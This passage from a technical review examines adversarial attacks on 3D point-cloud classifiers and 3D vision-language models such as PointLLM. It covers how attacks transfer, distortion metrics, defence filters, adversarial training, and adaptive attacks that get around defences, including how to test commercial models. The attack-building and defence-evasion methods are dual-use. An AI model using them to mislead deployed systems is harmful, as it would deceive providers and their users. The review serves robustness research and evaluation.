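A commercial model can give different answers to the same input, so the tester has to decide in advance how many answers to collect for each input and how to combine them. If an adversarial point cloud produces the target answer 30% of the time, the chance that at least one of five answers matches the target is 83%, and the chance that most of them do is 16%. The average rate of 30% is the best basis for comparing models, though an attacker who can retry may care more about the 83%.

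Providers can also update a model during a test. If the tester sends all the clean inputs on Monday and all the adversarial ones on Friday, an update on Wednesday would look like an effect of the attack. Mixing clean and adversarial inputs in random order avoids this, and sending the same small set of inputs at the start and end would help reveal a change.

Testers should report refusals separately, because the success rate depends on how they are counted. Suppose a model gives 40 right answers, 40 wrong answers and 20 refusals. The untargeted success rate is 40% if refusals count as failed attacks, 60% if they count as successes and 50% if they are excluded. Refusals could also distort similarity scores. Nie and colleagues' judge compares the victim model's descriptions of the adversarial picture and the target picture. If the model refuses to describe both, the two refusals could look nearly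 identical and count as a success.

### Distortion has no common unit

A coordinate bound, a Chamfer distance and a pixel bound measure different things, and no formula converts one into another.

A coordinate bound of 0.18 lets a point move up to 0.18 along each axis, and so up to 0.31 diagonally. The bound is the same whether the attacker moves one point or all 1,024, but the Chamfer distance can be about a thousand times larger when all of them move.

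Distortion measures computed on the same point clouds can give conflicting results. Liu and Cheung's untargeted vision attack on PointLLM had a Chamfer distance of 0.0181 on both ModelNet40 and Objaverse. On Objaverse, the Hausdorff distance was about half as large (0.0316 against 0.0605), but the curvature distortion was 73% larger. Which set of objects the attack distorted more therefore depends on which kind of distortion matters.

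Pixel bounds limit changes in brightness and colour, so they measure changes in an object's shape only indirectly. Suppose a grey chair with a pixel value of 80 stands against a white background with a value of 255. Moving the chair's outline by one pixel changes some values by 175, about eleven times the usual limit of 16, yet few people would notice. Conversely, in a flatly lit render, moving part of the chair straight towards the camera might change almost no pixels.

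Human judgments can provide a common scale for comparing changes to different types of input. One group of people could name each altered object, which would show whether the original label is still correct or the object now looks like the target. Another group could see a clean object beside an altered one and try to pick the altered one, with a 50% chance of guessing correctly. A researcher could then compare a bent point cloud with a noisy picture when people detect both changes equally often. People should see the same view that the model receives, since a dent that is obvious on a rotating object may be invisible in a single render.

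### The missing experiment

A direct test of 3D transfer would use several open models that read point clouds. Researchers would build adversarial clouds on all but one model, test them on the remaining model (the target), and repeat this with each model as the target. In some tests, they should also avoid building the clouds on any model with the same type of encoder as the target. Otherwise, a successful attack might show only that one Point-BERT model resembles another.

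To avoid underestimating transfer, the attack should combine the surrogates, resample the point cloud before each step and continue after the surrogates first fail. It should also run at several fixed levels of distortion, without using any outputs from the victim model.

Each victim would receive three versions of every object (clean, randomly deformed and adversarial), and each version both as built and after random resampling.

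| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Clean and clean resampled | Harm from resampling alone |
| Clean and randomly deformed | Harm from distortion alone |
| Randomly deformed and adversarial | Effect of the optimisation |
| The same difference before and after resampling | How far that effect depends on exact points |

Testing about 400 objects that the victim model names correctly would keep the margin of error below 5 percentage points. To get 400 such objects from ModelNet40 with PointLLM as the victim, a tester would need to start with about 800. Testing six versions of each of the 400 objects, with three answers per version, would take 7,200 requests per victim at each distortion level, or $72 at an assumed price of one cent per request.

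Researchers could then submit the same files to any commercial model that accepts point clouds, with the provider's permission. If the provider won't disclose its encoder, the researchers should state that they can't rule out that it is closely related to a surrogate.

For models that accept only images, the researchers would convert all three versions into surfaces and render them with the same cameras and lighting. If the adversarial renders caused no more errors than the randomly deformed ones, the conversion may have removed the attack. To check, the researchers could sample points from the finished surface and run them through the original surrogates. If the surrogates still fail, the adversarial shape survived the conversion and the image model was robust to it, at least from the views it received.

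## Which defences reduce transferred attacks?

Filtering a point cloud before a network classifies it does little against CoSA, the strongest transfer attack. In tests by Tang and colleagues on ModelNet40 at a budget of 0.18, point clouds that CoSA generated using PointNet misled an undefended DGCNN 55.1% of the time. With one of three common filters added, the rate was 54.7% to 58.2%. Adversarial training appears to lower the rate to 30.1%, but that figure is problematic.

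### Three filters and a training method

Random removal deletes a random subset of an object's points. *DUP-Net* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes a version in which each point has a 50% chance of staying. This should disrupt an attack that depends on a few exact points, but it also discards about half of the points.

Outlier removal looks for points that stand apart from the rest. For each point, the filter computes $d_i$, the average distance to its $k$ nearest neighbours, and keeps the point only if

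$$d_i < \bar{d} + \alpha\sigma,$$

where $\bar{d}$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of these distances over the whole cloud. Suppose nine points have a distance of 0.05 and a tenth, which the attacker pulled off the surface, has a distance of 0.35. The mean is then 0.08 and the standard deviation 0.09. With $\alpha = 1.1$ the threshold is about 0.18, so the filter drops the tenth point. A smooth bend moves neighbouring points together, which hardly changes these distances, so the filter leaves the bend in place.

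DUP-Net removes outliers and then uses a network to add points, which should restore the cloud's density and fill in its surface. A later filter, IF-Defense (Wu, Duan and colleagues, 2020), also removes outliers first. It then estimates the object's surface with a network trained on clean shapes, moves the points towards that surface and spreads them out evenly. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (2023) compares three of these filters on a cloud from which an attacker had deleted 200 points. Outlier removal left the cloud sparse, DUP-Net made it much denser, and IF-Defense made it smooth and nearly uniform.

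Adversarial training changes the network instead of the input. It looks for weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S}\, \mathcal{L}(x+\delta,\, y,\, \theta)\Big],$$

where $S$ is the set of allowed changes. At each step, an attack searches for the most damaging change to a training object, and the training then adjusts the weights so that the network still gives the right label.

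Adversarial training usually reduces accuracy on clean objects somewhat. Sun, Koenig and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks*, tested it against PGD, a white-box attack that takes repeated gradient steps and, after each one, brings the changes to the point cloud back within a set budget. At a budget of 0.05, adversarial training raised PointNet's accuracy under attack from 1.3% to 16.1%, but its accuracy on clean objects was 80.5%, compared with 88.3% for an ordinary PointNet. Robustness was limited partly because PointNet keeps only the largest value of each feature. When Sun and colleagues replaced that step with a learned layer that sorts the values first, accuracy under attack reached 47.0%.

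### CoSA against four defences

The table gives transfer rates in per cent from PointNet to DGCNN. The attacker built every cloud on an undefended PointNet, without taking the defence into account.

| Defence on DGCNN | 3D-Adv | KNN | AOF | CFG | CoSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 | 6.0 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 55.1 |
| Random removal | 11.9 | 29.6 | 46.1 | 44.2 | 58.2 |
| Outlier removal | 11.5 | 17.9 | 36.1 | 41.1 | 55.2 |
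| DUP-Net | 12.7 | 19.9 | 35.6 | 42.0 | 54.7 |
| Adversarial training | 7.0 | 10.9 | 19.6 | 23.1 | 30.1 |

If the tests used all 2,468 ModelNet40 test objects, each CoSA rate has a margin of error of about 2 points, so outlier removal and DUP-Net had no measurable effect on CoSA's rate. CoSA bends the whole shape and leaves few isolated points for a filter to remove.

In the adversarial training row, the rates for six of the seven attacks that Tang and colleagues tested on this pair of networks are 55% of the DUP-Net rates, exact to the printed decimal. CoSA's rate, for example, is 0.55 × 54.7 = 30.1. The same ratio holds for five of the seven attacks when PCT is the victim. Adversarial training and DUP-Net work in unrelated ways, so separate measurements should not keep a fixed ratio across attacks. The paper's description of the tests doesn't explain the pattern, which could be due to a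 mistake in preparing the table or a calculation that the paper leaves out. Until someone repeats the test, the 30.1% is weak evidence of how much adversarial training helps.

### Errors that the defence itself causes

Removing points at random raises 3D-Adv's success rate from 1.4% to 11.9%. This is probably because DGCNN misclassifies some objects when half of their points are missing, even without an attack, rather than because the removal strengthens the attack.

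DGCNN's accuracy on clean objects with each defence applied would settle the matter, but Tang and colleagues don't report it. Wu and colleagues measured it in their own tests on ModelNet40, and the table shows their results beside the 3D-Adv rates.

| Defence on DGCNN | Clean accuracy (%) | Clean accuracy lost (points) | Rise in 3D-Adv's rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal | 81.3 | 10.2 | 10.5 |
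| Outlier removal | 88.6 | 2.9 | 10.1 |
| DUP-Net | 53.5 | 38.0 | 11.3 |
| Adversarial training | 90.2 | 1.3 | 5.6 |

The two figures nearly match for random removal, which supports the explanation, but they don't match for the other defences. Outlier removal would fit if the defended rates counted every wrong answer, including errors that DGCNN makes without a defence, because the clean error rate with outlier removal is 11.4% and 3D-Adv's rate is 11.5%. But random removal would then no longer fit, since the clean error rate with that defence is 18.7%.

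Tang and colleagues must have set up DUP-Net or DGCNN differently from Wu and colleagues. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to 53.5% to DGCNN's links between neighbouring points, which change when DUP-Net adds new points. A filter that caused so many errors on clean objects would have pushed 3D-Adv's rate far above the 12.7% that Tang and colleagues report.

3D-Adv's rate can still serve as a rough estimate of the errors that each defence causes. Excluding the objects affected by those errors, CoSA's success rate is about 53% under random removal, 49% under outlier removal and 48% under DUP-Net, compared with 54% without a defence. The filters may therefore block a few of CoSA's clouds, but they cause at least as many new errors. KNN's rise from 6.0% to 29.6% under random removal is too large to be explained by these errors alone. Thinning the cloud may also make DGCNN more sensitive to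 the remaining distortion.

Filters do better against weaker attacks. When Wu and colleagues transferred AdvPC's point clouds from PointNet to DGCNN, accuracy was 74.5% without a filter, 78.5% with outlier removal and 85.6% with IF-Defense. They had also trained the classifier on clouds restored by IF-Defense, because otherwise its accuracy on clean clouds fell by up to 5%. This training gives IF-Defense an advantage over filters whose classifiers weren't trained on filtered clouds.

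### Encoders that link 3D data with language

The encoders closest to those in 3D VLMs are fragile under white-box attack. *Learning Robust 3D Representation from CLIP via Dual Denoising* (Luo, Qu and Gao, 2024) tested several that classify an object by comparing its features with those of each category's name. One was ULIP-2, the method behind PointLLM's encoder. The table gives accuracy on ModelNet40 in per cent. The C&W attack searches for a small change that causes a chosen wrong answer.

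| Encoder | Clean | PGD, budget 0.01 | PGD, budget 0.05 | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ULIP | 60.3 | 18.0 | 2.7 | 0.0 |
| ULIP-2 | 75.6 | 18.2 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| Uni3D | 86.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Dual denoising | 68.8 | 48.1 | 20.2 | 14.6 |

Uni3D is the most accurate model on clean objects but the least accurate under every attack, so clean accuracy does not predict robustness here. A budget of 0.01 is only half a per cent of the width of the point cloud.

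Dual denoising trains one branch of a network to remove noise from point clouds. A second branch, guided by the first, turns random noise into the features that CLIP gives to the matching picture or text. In use, the system adds noise to the incoming cloud several times and averages the results. It needs no adversarial training, but its clean accuracy is 17.5 points below that of Uni3D, a larger model trained on more data. Luo and colleagues report no tests against transferred attacks.

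In *Multimodal Robust Prompt Distillation for 3D Point Cloud Models*, Gu, Lu and colleagues (2025) test their defence against transferred attacks. They leave the main network unchanged and train prompts (short sets of extra input vectors) for its point and text encoders. Three other models act as teachers: an image encoder given depth images of the object, a stronger point-cloud model given the clean shape, and a text encoder. During training, they ignore a teacher on any object whose correct label is not among that teacher's top predictions.

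Eight kinds of adversarial point cloud were built on PointNet++ and transferred to the protected models. The table gives percentage accuracy on ModelNet40.

| Defence | Clean | Average of eight attacks | AOF | AdvPC | Share of clean accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0 | 46.9 | 20.6 | 18.6 | 66 |
| Random removal | 55.8 | 37.8 | 17.4 | 17.0 | 68 |
| Outlier removal | 65.6 | 44.9 | 20.2 | 18.4 | 69 |
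| DUP-Net | 61.7 | 40.1 | 16.7 | 15.8 | 65 |
| IF-Defense | 62.9 | 53.3 | 40.8 | 38.1 | 85 |
| Adversarial training | 90.0 | 62.4 | 38.1 | 29.3 | 69 |
| Robust prompt distillation | 90.5 | 65.7 | 36.2 | 26.4 | 73 |

The first three filters again lowered average accuracy below that of the undefended model. Prompt distillation has the highest average, but much of its lead over the undefended model existed before any attack. Its clean accuracy is 19.5 points higher, probably because training fitted its prompts to the ModelNet40 categories. Adversarial training has nearly the same advantage in clean accuracy. Testing a version with prompts trained only on clean objects would show how much of the gain is robustness.

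IF-Defense keeps the largest share of its clean accuracy and does best against AOF and AdvPC, the two attacks designed to transfer. Prompt distillation does worse than adversarial training against both. The averages overstate how well every defence works, because two of the eight attacks hardly worked even on PointNet++, which still classified 89.8% and 88.6% of the attacked point clouds correctly. Without those two attacks, prompt distillation averages 58.8% accuracy and adversarial training 55.4%.

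Gu and colleagues present prompt distillation as an alternative to resource-intensive adversarial examples, but they report in their supplement that they trained on a mixture of clean and PGD-attacked point clouds. Their method is therefore partly adversarial training.

They use an image teacher because, they argue, projecting a point cloud into an image often removes the effect of changes made to fool a point-cloud network. This argument is relevant to commercial models that accept only pictures. Their evidence for it is indirect. Removing the image teacher lowered average accuracy under white-box attack from 72.6% to 70.2%.

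### Attackers who know the defence

A defence can look strong only because the attacker ignored it. When Sun and colleagues tested DUP-Net, the defended system remained 84.5% accurate under an attack built on PointNet alone, but accuracy fell to 0.0% when they built the attack on the whole system.

Zhou and colleagues expected outlier removal to block gradients, because keeping or dropping a point is a yes-or-no decision. Sun and colleagues got around this by holding those decisions fixed during each step, computing the gradient through the remaining points, and then reapplying the filter. DUP-Net still made the attack harder, raising the average size of the change from 0.77 to 1.62.

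The attacker in that test had the classifier's weights, but a transfer attacker can do something similar without them by putting a copy of a published filter in front of the surrogate and optimising the adversarial point cloud against both. If the filter is random, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws. An adversarially trained surrogate may work better than an ordinary one against an adversarially trained victim, as *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* found for image classifiers. The CoSA tests include none of these steps, so they may understate what an informed attacker could achieve.

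Wu and colleagues tested IF-Defense against an attack designed with knowledge of the defence, and DGCNN's accuracy was 61.8%. The attack distorts the surface that IF-Defense estimates but doesn't use the classifier's output, so a better attack could lower accuracy further.

Dual denoising needs the same kind of test. Under a 10-step PGD attack with a budget of 0.01, it was 43.4% accurate when it added noise to the cloud and 21.7% accurate when it didn't. About half of its apparent robustness therefore depends on the noise, and Luo and colleagues describe no attack that averages over it. Accuracy was also higher under a 50-step attack, at 48.1%. More steps should not make an attack weaker, so the noise may have interfered with the attack's search.

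The results for prompt distillation are also suspect. With this defence, accuracy was 40.0% under white-box AdvPC but only 26.4% on AdvPC clouds transferred from PointNet++. An attacker with full access to the model should do at least as well as one without it, so unless the transferred clouds were more distorted, the white-box search missed inputs that would have fooled it.

None of these studies tested a defence on a commercial model, and none reports which defences OpenAI, Anthropic or Google use or how the companies test them. Any such tests would most likely be in the companies' own safety documents. Outside researchers have tried higher reasoning effort on commercial models and found that it did not consistently protect them. A convincing test of a provider's defence would report accuracy on clean inputs with and without the defence, and the success rate of attacks built with the defence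 in place.
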